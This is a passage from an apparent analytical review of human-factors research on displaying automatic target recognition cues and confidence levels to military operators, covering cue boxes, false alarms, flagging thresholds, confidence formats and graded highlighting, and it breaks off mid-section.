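People often disagree about the costs of different recognition errors. In *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, Kerns (2007) built a spreadsheet for comparing five ATR algorithms for the US Air Force. Kerns decided against focusing on a table of error costs because such costs are subjective and "can vary widely from one user to the next". The thesis instead describes a ranking from earlier Air Force research. In this ranking, calling a friendly or neutral object hostile, or the reverse, is a critical error. Confusing one hostile type with another is non-critical, and calling a friendly object "unknown" is a lesser error.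 Commanders could probably agree on this ranking more easily than on numbers. But it puts firing on a friend and letting an enemy pass in the same category, so it doesn't give the ratio between those two costs, which the threshold for using force depends on.

Kerns also suggests adjusting thresholds to the surroundings, for example by raising the threshold for a target that is unlikely to be in the area. This has roughly the same effect as correcting the scores for the base rate, so developers should do only one of the two.

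The consequences of a mistake also help determine how specific a label should be. The software divided its score for the tank at the edge of the wood among T-72, T-90 and other tanks. If the operator would respond to all of them the same way, confusing them does no harm and the display can lead with "tank, 0.80". If a T-90 calls for a different weapon, the operator needs the separate scores.

### Finding out what users need

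Designers also need to know what operators do with a marked object. In *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense*, Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998) studied this on JSTARS, a US Air Force aircraft that used radar to watch vehicles on the ground. Recognition software from Sandia National Laboratories searched the aircraft's SAR images for mobile missile launchers.

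The evaluators interviewed two image analysts and broke the job into steps: retrieving an image, adjusting its contrast, searching it, identifying objects, and passing the location to a fighter or a ground unit. The prototype supported these steps poorly because engineers had designed it mainly for handling image files. It also ran separately from the aircraft's main display, so operators lost track of the wider situation while using it. One operator found that cropping an image before saving it removed the target's latitude and longitude, which the fighter would need.

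Four operators then rated, in a questionnaire, how each of five kinds of ATR information affected their situational awareness, and three of them also rated its effect on workload. On both scales, 3 means no effect and 5 is the best score, so a workload score below 3 means more work.

| Information | What it showed | Awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target description | Launcher with its missile raised, lowered or absent | 4.5 | 2.7 |
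| Target coordinates | Position in the image | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Cue boxes | A box around the object | 4.75 | 3.7 |
| Results summary | Probability, in an optional window | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Colour coding | Box colours that the operator could choose | 4.75 | 3.3 |

Riegler and colleagues concluded that the software improved awareness without increasing workload. The workload finding is doubtful, since three of the five averages are below 3 and come from only three people. One of the three said that every kind of information added work, and warned that unless the software became part of the normal display, using it would be "one person's only task". The operators liked the software, but the evaluation did not count hits, misses or false alarms, so it does not show whether they found more launchers with it.

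The operators' specific requests are more useful than the average ratings. All four gave confidence levels the highest possible rating for importance, and three asked for a confidence value with the software's label. One wanted something as simple as "60, 70, 80%". The operators wanted this number next to the box, where they were already looking, but the software put the probability it calculated in the optional summary window, which had the lowest average rating on both scales.

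The software examined each object in three stages, and operators could choose a box colour for each stage. The colour therefore showed how far the algorithm had got, which did not correspond to any step in the operator's work. Operators liked choosing their own colours, but the evaluators recommended one scheme for every workstation, because someone moving between screens could misread a colour another operator had chosen. They proposed red for immediate attention, yellow for caution and green or white for a satisfactory state, with a different box shape for identified targets. They also found red text hard to read on a grey radar image, so the most urgent labels would need larger and brighter letters.

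### When more information does not help

The JSTARS operators also asked for coordinates below the label and for each launcher's height, width and length. Each request is reasonable, but meeting all of them may make the display slower to use.

Extra information does not always help people, even when it is relevant. In a US Army experiment, 24 people directed units around a map to capture high-value targets. They received one, five or nine reports of each target's location. Half the reports were correct and the others were off by one square, so combining several could reveal the exact position. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly was much faster with five or nine than with one. The participants averaged 19 seconds per target with one report and 21 seconds with five or nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

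In a follow-up experiment, 28 pairs of people worked together, one as an intelligence officer and the other as an operations officer. In some pairs, both people could see all the information, while in others each person saw only the information for their own role. Sharing all the information did not significantly change how quickly pairs captured targets, but people in the pairs that shared it reported less awareness of the situation and less trust in their partners.

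The same experiment tested labels showing how reliable each source of reports was. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target with correct labels, 13.2 seconds with no labels and 17.0 seconds when the labels were swapped. Only the swapped labels made a statistically significant difference. An ATR confidence value is a similar label, so showing a badly calibrated one may do more harm than showing none.

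The right amount of detail also depends on how accurate the software is. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty that compared three aids for people picking targets from noisy scenes. One aid named the closest match, another added a confidence rating, and a third listed the three closest matches in order. People did best with the list when the software's false-alarm rate was 10%, but worst with it when the rate was 40%. Most participants said they would want one match with a confidence rating when time was short, which is close to what the JSTARS operators requested.

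### What marks do to a search

Searching a cluttered image is slow because people often have to examine objects one at a time. A box around an object draws the operator's eye there first, which saves time if that object is the target. Otherwise, the operator loses time and may stop searching before reaching the target. Gardony, Okano and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that conspicuous marks, like those in computer-aided medical diagnosis, draw attention so strongly that people miss unmarked targets.

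See and colleagues measured both effects on SAR images from an F-15 radar. Twelve observers, none with operational radar experience, looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 images, each shown both with four cue boxes and without any. Every image contained the launcher, a truck of similar shape and a communications van. Observers clicked on the object they thought was the launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

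Overall, observers found the launcher in 79% of images both with and without the boxes, and took about five and a half seconds in each case. But these results combine three very different kinds of image.

| What the four boxes marked | Launcher found | Average time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.1 |
| No vehicles, only background | 71% | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
| Launcher and truck | 80% | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
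| Launcher, truck and van | 88% | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

When all four boxes were wrong, observers were slower and less accurate than without boxes. The slowdown was greatest among scattered pine trees, where observers took 14.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.6 seconds without boxes. See and colleagues conclude that a cueing system has to be reliable or operators may do better without it.

The comparison probably overstates the harm, though. The software placed the boxes, so the images in which it missed every vehicle may also have been harder for people, while the 79% is an average over all 180 images, including easier ones. Each observer had also searched the same 60 difficult images without boxes, and comparing results on only those images would have separated the effect of the boxes from the difficulty of the images. The open-field results also suggest that the images differed, because observers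 found the launcher every time when the boxes marked only background, but 86% of the time when they marked all three vehicles.

Both kinds of image with a correctly marked launcher had three other boxes, but observers did better when two of those were on the truck and the van. The instructions had told them that three bright reflections close together were a good sign of a launcher, and boxes on all three vehicles would have made that pattern easier to see. The usual scoring counts the boxes on the truck and van as false alarms, so a developer who raised the threshold to remove them could improve the score while making the display less useful to observers.

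The observers' higher confidence with cueing looks more like a risk than the benefit See and colleagues consider it to be. Among the scattered pines, average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 with boxes, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. An operator who becomes surer without becoming more accurate has less reason to ask for a second sensor or wait for a better view.

Soldiers have benefited more clearly from cues. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) had 28 soldiers detect and identify simulated people in a virtual environment, by day and at night. The soldiers detected more people with the automatic detection aid, especially at night. They were also better at telling friend from enemy when the aid had marked the figure with a box. The boxes may have helped the soldiers examine marked figures,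 or the soldiers may have paid less attention to unmarked ones.

The researchers also made the aid more likely to mark one side than the other, so a box gave some information about identity even without a label. Suppose an aid marks 90% of enemies and 60% of friendly soldiers, and the two groups are equally large. Then 60% of marked figures are enemies, compared with 20% of unmarked ones, and a soldier who reads every box as "enemy" will be wrong about 40% of marked figures. Reiner and colleagues found that soldiers adjusted their judgments in the right direction, but by less than the aid's bias justified.

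Telling soldiers about such a bias appears to help them take it into account. Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* describes the Canadian simulator, in which yellow boxes appeared in the sight of a modified rifle and researchers told participants how reliable the aid was. Hollands told Motherboard that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Jamieson argued that an aid "doesn't have to be perfect" and that explaining its reliability might be a better use of effort. That seems right for detection at night, when soldiers struggle without an aid, but how much error they can tolerate depends on the kind of error the aid makes.

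### False marks and missing marks

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, directly compared missed targets with false alarms. They analysed results from 140 students and online workers who clicked on tanks in computer-generated grassland scenes, helped by an aid that showed tank icons floating above some objects. One group's aid left some tanks unmarked but never marked anything else, while the other group's aid marked every tank but also some houses. The share of correct cases ranged from 25% to 100% in six steps, and everyone also searched without an aid.

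False marks did much more harm than missing ones. Participants with marked houses were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as participants with unmarked tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Even a small share of false marks led them to miss more tanks than they had without an aid, although the aid had marked every tank. Participants with unmarked tanks never did worse than without an aid, because they searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves, which they reported was more tiring. False marks did more harm at greater distances, because participants could not easily check whether a faraway object was a house.

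The group with false marks spent less time on each scene as the aid got worse. Monfort and colleagues suggest that these participants were overwhelmed and gave up. But the number of tanks may also have mattered. At 25% reliability, the group with missing marks had 36 tanks to find across nine scenes, 27 of them unmarked. The group with false marks had 9 tanks and 27 marked houses. Fewer tanks meant fewer clicks, which would shorten the search even if participants were trying hard. People may also search less carefully when targets are rare, so this group's higher miss rate may not be entirely due to the marks.

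Unmarked targets may cause more trouble in the field than they did in this experiment. The participants had practised with an aid that left most tanks unmarked, so they knew they had to search for themselves. An operator whose aid has marked every target for a month has little reason to keep searching the rest of the screen. The participants also had no time limit and no other task. A gunner may have to operate a robot as well, a combination that Chen and Terrence simulated with imperfect visual and touch cues.

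Participants trusted the two aids about equally, even though one hurt their performance and the other did not. Designers therefore can't rely on users' opinions to find out whether a display has too many false marks. The same caution applies to the ratings from the four JSTARS operators, who all rated the ATR information as useful.

### Setting the flagging threshold

The table below shows how much the choice of threshold changes the operator's work in the earlier example of 50 launchers among 10,000 objects. It compares the same detector at three thresholds, assuming normal curves of equal width and ten seconds to check each mark.

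| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Launchers marked | Launchers hidden | False marks | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 995 | 2.9 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 45 | 5 | 100 | 24 minutes |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 35 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 minutes |

The cost rule can help choose a threshold. With the illustrative costs for a second look, finding one launcher is worth up to 49 wasted looks. Lowering the threshold from high to middle marks 10 more launchers and adds about 90 false marks, or 9 per extra launcher, which is well within that limit. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 200 false marks per extra launcher, which exceeds the limit.

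This calculation counts only the seconds spent checking false marks. Monfort and colleagues' results suggest that false marks can also make people overlook correctly marked targets. If so, the best threshold is higher than this calculation implies.

Several older experiments reviewed by See and colleagues tested how many false marks people could tolerate. In a 1986 Air Force simulation, operators without an automatic aid designated the correct target with a probability of 0.67. With the aid, the probability was 0.93 with no false marks per image, 0.90 with one and 0.67 with three, so three false marks cancelled the benefit. In a 1980 experiment, people found more than four false marks distracting but were also uneasy when there were very few. These limits apply to one image at a time on the displays of the period and may not hold for live video or a headset.

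A single reliability figure is also an unsafe guide to whether an aid will help. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviews estimated that automation starts to help at about 70% reliability, but cautions that this figure pools many different kinds of study and needs further investigation before anyone applies it to target search. The 2018 experiment supports that caution, since aids with the same reliability helped or harmed depending on whether they missed tanks or marked houses.

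Another option is to show a fixed number of marks, however strong or weak they are. This suits a helicopter crew that has less than a minute to study an area and, at ten seconds per mark, could check only about five. See and colleagues used a version of this rule. Their detector had found between 0 and 51 possible objects per image, and they displayed the strongest four. But a fixed number puts weak objects on the screen when there are too few strong ones. A designer can avoid this by setting both a maximum number and a minimum probability. The display can also show the operator how many objects above the minimum were left out.

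Some designs let soldiers adjust the threshold themselves. Monfort and colleagues expect soldiers to lower it because missing an enemy seems more dangerous than checking a few extra marks. Lowering it too far could make them miss more enemies, and the trust ratings suggest they might not notice. The researchers therefore recommend limiting the setting, training soldiers, or both. A limit makes sense for a gunner under fire, but an image analyst with an hour to search for a rare launcher may have good reason to choose a much lower threshold.

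A display can mark weak candidates less prominently than strong ones. It can box the objects that need attention now and list the others, or highlight them softly, for the operator to check when there is time. The list should also include objects that the software cannot name. Kerns suggests that the display could show no symbol for an object that resembles nothing in the library. That would avoid marking rocks and bushes, but it would also leave a new type of launcher unmarked.

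None of this helps with objects that the software never detected. Operators have to find those themselves, which takes time and a clear view of the image. The JSTARS evaluators recommended a simple switch to turn the marks off, and See and colleagues gave their observers one. If software is unreliable at long range, Monfort and colleagues suggest having it mark only nearby targets while the operator concentrates on distant ones. The operator would then know that a distant area without marks still needs searching. Their experiment did not test this arrangement, which would leave people to find the distant targets that they were also more likely to miss.

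## Displaying how sure the machine is

The display has to show the software's confidence in each label. The JSTARS operators asked for a plain number next to the box. A number is exact and takes little space, but the operator has to look away from the vehicle to read it. Operators wouldn't have to read a glow that brightens with confidence, but they would find it hard to tell 0.80 from 0.90 by brightness alone. The table compares nine ways of showing the tank's score of 0.80.

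| Format | What the operator does | Main cost | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number: "80%" | Reads two digits | Text can cover the target | An uncalibrated score looks like a true probability |
| Words: "probable tank" | Reads a phrase and recalls what it stands for | More text than a number | Two operators give the same word different values |
| Three bands: low, middle, high | Recognises one of three marks | Loses detail | 0.89 and 0.91 look far apart if the boundary is 0.90 |
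| Shape: a square instead of a circle | Recalls what the shape means | Training | Shapes have no natural order and may suggest a type of object |
| Colour: amber | Compares the colour with a remembered scale | Training, and trouble for colour-blind operators | Red could mean "hostile", "urgent" or "unsure" |
| Filled bar: four-fifths full | Judges a length | Space beside every box | On a friend-to-enemy scale, half full looks like a moderate threat |
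| Ten dots: eight filled | Counts or estimates | More space than a number | Rounding hides small differences and exaggerates others |
| Animation: "tank" in eight frames out of ten | Watches and averages | Several seconds, and distracting movement | A short glance catches an unusual run of frames |
| Graded highlight: a fairly bright glow | Compares the brightness of several marks | Tints or blurs the picture | A glow on dark ground looks stronger than the same glow on light ground |

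### Numbers, words and bands

A University of Haifa study, *Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images*, tested several of these formats with twelve expert analysts, who examined SAR images in which recognition software had marked objects as targets. Some images showed the software's confidence in each mark as a number, and others showed it by the shape drawn around the object. Both formats used three levels: below 0.70, about 0.80 and over 0.90. The remaining images had a plain ellipse around every marked object and did not show confidence.

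The analysts did no better with confidence levels than without them. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and d' were all similar, though the plain ellipses led to slightly fewer false alarms, a difference on the border of statistical significance. The levels still affected the analysts' decisions, making them less ready to accept a low-confidence mark, whether or not it was on a real target. When the researchers pooled the results for numbers and shapes, both hits and false alarms fell as confidence fell across the three levels.

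It may seem odd that people can use accurate information and gain nothing from it. A calculation with invented figures shows how small the gain can be. Suppose half the marks have a 95% chance of being targets and the other half have a 60% chance, and the analyst's own sensitivity is d' = 2. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the analyst makes the fewest errors by setting the bias c for each mark at

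c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d'

where p is the chance that the mark is on a target. An analyst who can't tell the two kinds of mark apart has to use the average chance, 77.5%, which gives c = −0.62 and 88% correct decisions. With the levels on the screen, the analyst can use c = −1.47 for the strong marks and −0.20 for the weak ones, and gets 90% right. Even perfect use of the levels adds only about two percentage points, which a study of twelve people would probably miss.

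The real gain could be even smaller, because the calculation assumes that the analyst and the software make unrelated errors. A blurred or half-hidden vehicle is likely to be hard for both to identify, so the analyst may already doubt the objects that the software scores low. The Haifa researchers argued that confidence levels would still help in real operations. That is possible, especially if analysts there have less time to study each object, but their experiment does not directly support it.

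The same pattern appeared in a larger experiment that showed confidence in words. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. These students were no more accurate overall than the rest. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, took longer and reported a heavier workload.

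Other formats have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues review experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged, with advice from software, whether there were more blue or orange dots. Showing the software's confidence as a numerical rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 did not improve their use of the advice. In a study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw a graph of the software's changing confidence about ice on the aircraft followed less of its wrong advice. But many reported always going against low-confidence advice, including when it was right. Alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", have worked better than alarms with only two states.

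Another problem with verbal scales is that people may not space the steps evenly. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), participants used a forecast with a low, medium or high confidence rating to decide whether to turn something off. At a forecast risk of 25%, they were generally more likely to turn it off when confidence was low than when it was high, but at 50% and 75% they were less likely to. Low confidence therefore weakened the forecast's influence both for and against turning it off. The effect of medium confidence did not consistently fall between the other two. Whether the rating appeared as text or with a small symbol made no meaningful difference.

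Adding "low confidence" to a calibrated score of 0.80 on a target display could lead an operator to discount the score further. The score already includes the doubt, so the operator would count it twice. It would be safer to keep such words for unfamiliar objects, where the score may mean nothing.

The wording of a simple alert can matter too. *The message matters*, a study of people searching mammograms for rare cancers, compared definite messages that a cancer was present with more tentative ones. It cites earlier work in which people who thought the software was less accurate searched the image more thoroughly. "Possible tank" may therefore be a better label than "tank" if the designer wants the operator to keep looking.

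Operators' experience with the software may affect their trust in it more than the display format does. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada et al., 2020) compared seven ways of showing an image classifier's confidence, including no display, a number, bar charts and scatter plots. The study also varied which images people saw while helping to train the classifier. The choice of images was the main influence on trust, and people who had seen only high-confidence images later changed fewer of the classifier's labels. Operators trained on clear, easy targets may likewise place too much trust in a confidence score of 0.80 in the field.

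### Shape, colour, size and opacity

Visual marks give operators less to read, but operators have to learn what they mean. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes an experiment in which people corrected software-drawn boxes on street scenes. A coloured bar ran from blue, for low uncertainty about a box's position, to red, for high uncertainty. The JSTARS evaluators had proposed red for objects that need immediate attention, so an operator who moved from one system to the other could mistake the most uncertain result for the most urgent. To guard against confusion, the street-scene experiment included a tutorial and excluded participants who failed a comprehension test. An army could not exclude gunners so easily.

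*Uncertain Pointer* (Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of visual marks. Forty people watched videos simulating the view through augmented-reality glasses. Marks on three to five objects used colour, opacity, size or a percentage to show how likely each object was to be the one the user meant. Participants counted the marked objects, then clicked on the most and least likely ones.

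Percentages led to the fewest errors in counting and in finding the least certain object, and opacity led to the most. Participants found percentages the easiest to interpret, but they could see the objects best when the marks varied in opacity, and worst when they varied in size or used text. One participant called the percentages "easy to understand but distracting". The format had no significant effect on finding the most certain object. A gunner who only needs the strongest candidate may therefore manage with marks that vary in opacity, while an analyst comparing several weak candidates will want percentages.

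Tsai and colleagues found that outlines were the worst place to show degrees of certainty, probably because a thin line has so little area to vary. This is a problem for the usual ATR display, which draws a thin box around each object. Marks placed outside the object did best. The participants used an ordinary screen, were in no danger and did not have to identify anything, so the ranking may change in a moving headset. The ranking also depends on how large the marks are, since an earlier driving study found opacity clearer than size when the marks covered large stretches of road.

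Designers who use opacity or colour also have to allow for the way people perceive them. Tsai and colleagues set the strength of their marks with Stevens' power law:

perceived strength = k × (physical strength)^a

The exponent a, which relates a mark's displayed value to how strong it looks, was set to 1 for size, 1.7 for opacity and 1.8 for colour saturation. With an exponent of 1.7, a mark at half opacity looks only 0.5^1.7, or 31%, as strong as a solid one. A display that set opacity equal to confidence would therefore make a score of 0.50 look much weaker than it is. The designer would need an opacity of about 67% to make the mark look half as strong as a solid one.

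The confidence value can go inside the mark, beside it or on another part of the display. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared integrated and separate placement in *Beyond Identity* (2011), a study of reliability displays for combat identification. In a headset, information laid over the scene saves the soldier from looking elsewhere but adds clutter. *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, a study aimed at military tasks, found that the headset's advantage over a separate display shrinks as the scene and the display become more crowded. Showing a number only for the object the operator has selected can limit the clutter.

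### Bars and dots in a decision to shoot

The formats so far are mostly for people who have time to compare objects. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested a filled bar and a row of ten dots on 36 soldiers who had to decide quickly whether a figure was an enemy. The soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a simulated soldier walk towards them from 50 or 75 metres away. They judged the figure by its camouflage, which the researchers had blended so that some patterns were clear and others almost evenly mixed. They also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

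A box surrounded the figure in every condition. In two of the three, a bar or a row of dots above the box showed the software's estimate on a scale from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy). The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. The researchers analysed data from 29 soldiers after excluding data affected by discomfort, very poor performance, drowsiness and missing recordings.

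The researchers had expected the estimates to reduce errors, and the dots to work best, because people often understand "8 out of 10" more easily than "80%". There was little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. However, both seemed to make "enemy" answers less accurate for distant figures with the clearest camouflage. In these cases, 18% of "enemy" answers were wrong with the box alone, 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots.

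These percentages are shares of the soldiers' answers. The 18% means that 18% of the figures they called enemies were friendly, and not that they called 18% of the friendly figures enemies. The second rate matters more for friendly fire, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of it. Half the figures were enemies. If e is the share of "enemy" answers, then with the box alone, the enemies consist of the 82% of "enemy" answers that were right and the 38% of "friendly" answers that were wrong:

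0.82e + 0.38(1 − e) = 0.50, so e = 0.27

The last two columns below come from this calculation.

| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong | Friendly figures called enemy | Enemy figures called friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box alone | 18% | 38% | about 10% | about 55% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% | about 39% | about 39% |
| Box and ten dots | 33% | 37% | about 29% | about 42% |

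The method seems sound enough for a rough estimate. Across both distances and all three displays, it gives an estimate that soldiers answered "enemy" for 36% of the clearest figures, close to the 34% the researchers report.

Gardony and colleagues suggest that military training had made the soldiers reluctant to call a figure an enemy, and that the soldiers became less cautious when they relied on the display to judge a figure they could barely see. The estimated rates fit that explanation, since soldiers with the bar or dots missed fewer enemies but also mistook about three or four times as many friendly figures for enemies. If shooting a friend is much worse than letting an enemy come closer, the harm from these added mistakes outweighs the benefit of missing fewer enemies.

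The numbers are too uncertain to settle the matter. The 39% for the bar is given with a 95% interval of 1% to 22%, which does not contain it. The interval is probably a copying error, because the same one is given for nearby figures with the box alone. The researchers also report no difference between wrong "enemy" and wrong "friendly" answers with the bar, which fits the 39%. The intervals for the box, 6% to 34%, and the dots, 20% to 47%, overlap. Each soldier saw only four distant, clearly marked figures with each display, and the published comparisons are between "enemy" and "friendly" answers, not between displays.

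Speed may have contributed, because the soldiers may often have answered while a distant figure's estimate was still poor. The researchers awarded points and occasionally ended a trial early to encourage fast decisions, and the soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in an earlier version. The researchers could not analyse response times because a coding error had added a variable delay of about a second to the times for distant figures.

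The scale may also have misled some soldiers. A half-full bar meant the software could not tell friend from enemy, but a soldier in a hurry might have read it as a moderate threat. An empty bar meant the software was certain the figure was friendly, though on many displays it would mean no information had arrived. A scale with "friendly" at one end, "enemy" at the other and "unknown" in the middle would at least make the neutral point visible.

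Animation can also show a probability. A hypothetical outcome plot shows a rapid series of possible results, with each result appearing in proportion to its probability. If a target scored 0.80 as a tank, its label would read "tank" in about eight frames out of ten. Gardony and colleagues modelled their changing displays on these plots, citing research that found they help people judge a range of possible values better than error bars do.

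A gunner might not have time to watch enough frames to estimate the probability. At ten independent frames a second, a 0.3-second glance takes in three frames. If each has a 0.80 chance of reading "tank", there is a 51% chance that all three do. Estimating the 0.80 to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 60 frames, or six seconds of accurate counting. An image analyst could spare six seconds, but could read "80%" much faster.

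### Graded highlighting

Software can make likely targets stand out more than unlikely ones by changing the picture itself instead of adding a mark. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, call this soft highlighting, and they call the use of ordinary boxes hard highlighting. They tinted grey satellite images red, with a stronger tint where a neural network gave a higher probability of a target. The tint did not change the brightness of any pixel, so it did not hide the detail underneath. For hard highlighting, they used the same network but drew a red box wherever the probability passed 0.5.

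Their first four experiments used grids of handwritten digits and simulated classifiers. In one, 25 people had to find ten 2s among a hundred digits, and darker digits were more likely to be targets. Even a weak classifier, with a d' of 0.75, cut the average time to find eight targets from 11.4 to 10.7 seconds. In another, 41 people using three weak classifiers found more targets with soft highlighting than with hard highlighting.

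The other three experiments used satellite images and a neural network trained to find McDonald's restaurants. When every image contained one, people took 9.7 seconds on average without help and 5.4 seconds with soft highlighting. In a separate comparison, they took 7.4 seconds with boxes and 5.2 seconds with soft highlighting. They also clicked on fewer wrong places with soft highlighting. The last two experiments each had 90 participants, and a third of the images contained no restaurant.

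| Measure | No highlighting | Boxes | Soft highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with a buzzer after each wrong click | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Time before giving up on an empty image | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Restaurants found, with no feedback until the final answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (d') in the same test, all participants combined | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

People with soft highlighting also outperformed the network, whose d' was about 2.0 to 2.2 on the same scale. In the experiment with the buzzer, soft highlighting helped with restaurants that the network had scored below 0.5 and left unboxed. The faint tint on these restaurants gave people some information that the boxes did not. When there was no buzzer, both kinds of highlighting led to more false alarms on empty images than no highlighting did. The advantage of soft highlighting over boxes in d' was also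 marginal when Kneusel and Mozer calculated it for each person separately.

The extra time on empty images matters more when targets are rare. Suppose an analyst searches 100 images, one of which contains a target, and the rates from the experiment with the buzzer hold. Compared with boxes, soft highlighting would add 1.7 seconds to each of the 99 empty images, or nearly three minutes in total, and raise the chance of finding the target by eight percentage points. That is about 35 extra minutes of searching for each additional target found. An analyst looking for a missile launcher would accept that, but one counting trucks might not.

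Novices searching still images are also doing a rather different task from soldiers watching a moving person. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* reports a test of the idea on 40 soldiers, who did an earlier version of the friend-or-enemy task. The approaching figure was surrounded by a yellow glow, a yellow box, or no mark. The glow did not vary with confidence, so the experiment tested only whether a soft mark works better than a box.

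The glow made little difference to performance. The soldiers made about as many errors with it as with the box or no mark, and noticed the approaching figure no sooner. They decided when the figure was about 27 metres away with the glow and 25 metres with the box, but they decided as early with no mark as with the glow. They also rated the glow as more frustrating than no mark (45 versus 36), and the more frustrated soldiers tended to make more errors with it. With the glow, the soldiers detected 81% of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure, compared with 90% of those who appeared at set times.

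Several soldiers said the glow hurt their eyes, and they spent more time looking at the surroundings when it was on. The researchers had given it a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and they think this made it flicker as the figure walked. They had also varied the glow's width slightly four times a second to imitate unstable software. The discomfort may therefore come from this particular glow, and a smoother one might do better. However, a glow that changed with the machine's confidence would still add more movement.

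### The US Army's recommendations

Two years before that test, Larkin, Geuss and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory had recommended a graded glow for displays in rifle sights and headsets, in an article published by DSIAC (2020), a US defence information centre. They wanted highlights to show degrees of threat and certainty, and to be part of the target's appearance instead of a separate shape around it. In their example, every person in view has a faint glow of one colour, which brightens as the probability of a threat rises.

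The argument for this design comes mostly from research on attention and memory. People can hold only a few things in mind, and a box with a percentage beside it requires them to combine three: the target, the box and the number. Larkin and colleagues reasoned that a single object that varied in brightness would be easier to take in. They proposed yellow because red could be confused with the aiming mark in a sight and green with leaves, and colour-blind soldiers may have trouble with both colours.

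At the time, only some of this advice had direct experimental support.

| Recommendation | Evidence in 2020 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show degrees, not just target or non-target | Soft highlighting beat boxes in still images | The bar and dots did not reduce soldiers' overall errors |
| Put the highlight on the target itself | General research on attention and memory | A glow around a walking figure did not reduce errors and was more frustrating than no mark |
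| Build certainty into the highlight | Studies of other kinds of uncertainty display | Opacity was the hardest of four formats to read, but hid the least |
| Use yellow | Two studies with yellow marks in indoor simulators | The later soldier test used only yellow, so it did not compare colours |
| Change the highlight gradually | General research on distraction | No direct test among these experiments |

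Larkin and colleagues acknowledged that yellow still needed testing in daylight and in different terrain. It may be a poor choice against dry grass or sand. Their other two recommendations are about how to test such displays, including with unmarked targets and false marks.

The results of Tsai and colleagues raise a problem for the glow. The properties that make a mark unobtrusive also make its level hard to read, so one mark may not be able to stay unobtrusive and show confidence clearly. A display could mark the candidates with a soft glow and show the confidence as a number when the operator selects one. These experiments did not test that combination.

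### Keeping the value steady

The software's confidence in a moving target changes from frame to frame because of noise and changes in the view. If a tank's score runs 0.88, 0.91, 0.89, 0.92 and the display changes colour at 0.90, the mark will change colour with every update. Larkin and colleagues warned that such changes can look like flicker and draw attention away from other targets. They also warned that people may learn to ignore a place where the software first showed a non-threat, and then miss a threat that appears there later.

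Designers can reduce the flicker by averaging over time. A simple method combines each new score with the value already on the screen:

new displayed value = 0.2 × new score + 0.8 × old displayed value

If the display updates ten times a second and the noise in successive scores is independent, this averaging cuts the random variation to a third. Errors in neighbouring video frames tend to be similar, so the real improvement will be smaller. Averaging also delays the display, which takes about a second to show 90% of a lasting change. It can also disturb the calibration, so developers have to check the displayed values as well as the raw scores.

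Displays with bands benefit from different thresholds for moving up and moving down. The mark might move into the top band at 0.90 but leave it only below 0.80. The mark on the tank in the example would then change colour only once, at 0.91. The drawback is that a tank scored at 0.85 could be in either band, depending on its recent scores.

Both methods can hide a change that the operator needs to see. If a person pulls out a weapon, a glow that brightens slowly may delay the soldier's reaction by a second. A sudden change would be more useful because it attracts attention. If the software loses its evidence, for example because the tank drives behind a wall, lowering the displayed confidence gradually would leave a confident mark on the screen after the evidence had gone. Designers can smooth small variations and show large, sustained changes at once, but they have to decide how large a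 change must be and how long it must last. A slow setting may suit an analyst watching a parked vehicle but could be dangerous for a gunner.

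## Displaying rival identities, disagreeing sensors and uncertain positions

A confidence value describes only one label, even when it is steady and well designed. Suppose the software gives a second vehicle four calibrated scores: T-72 0.55, T-90 0.30, truck 0.10 and bus 0.05. A screen that shows only "T-72" has a 55% chance of being right. It leaves out the 85% chance that the vehicle is one of the two tanks and the 5% chance that it is a bus, which may be full of passengers. The table compares four ways of showing these scores.

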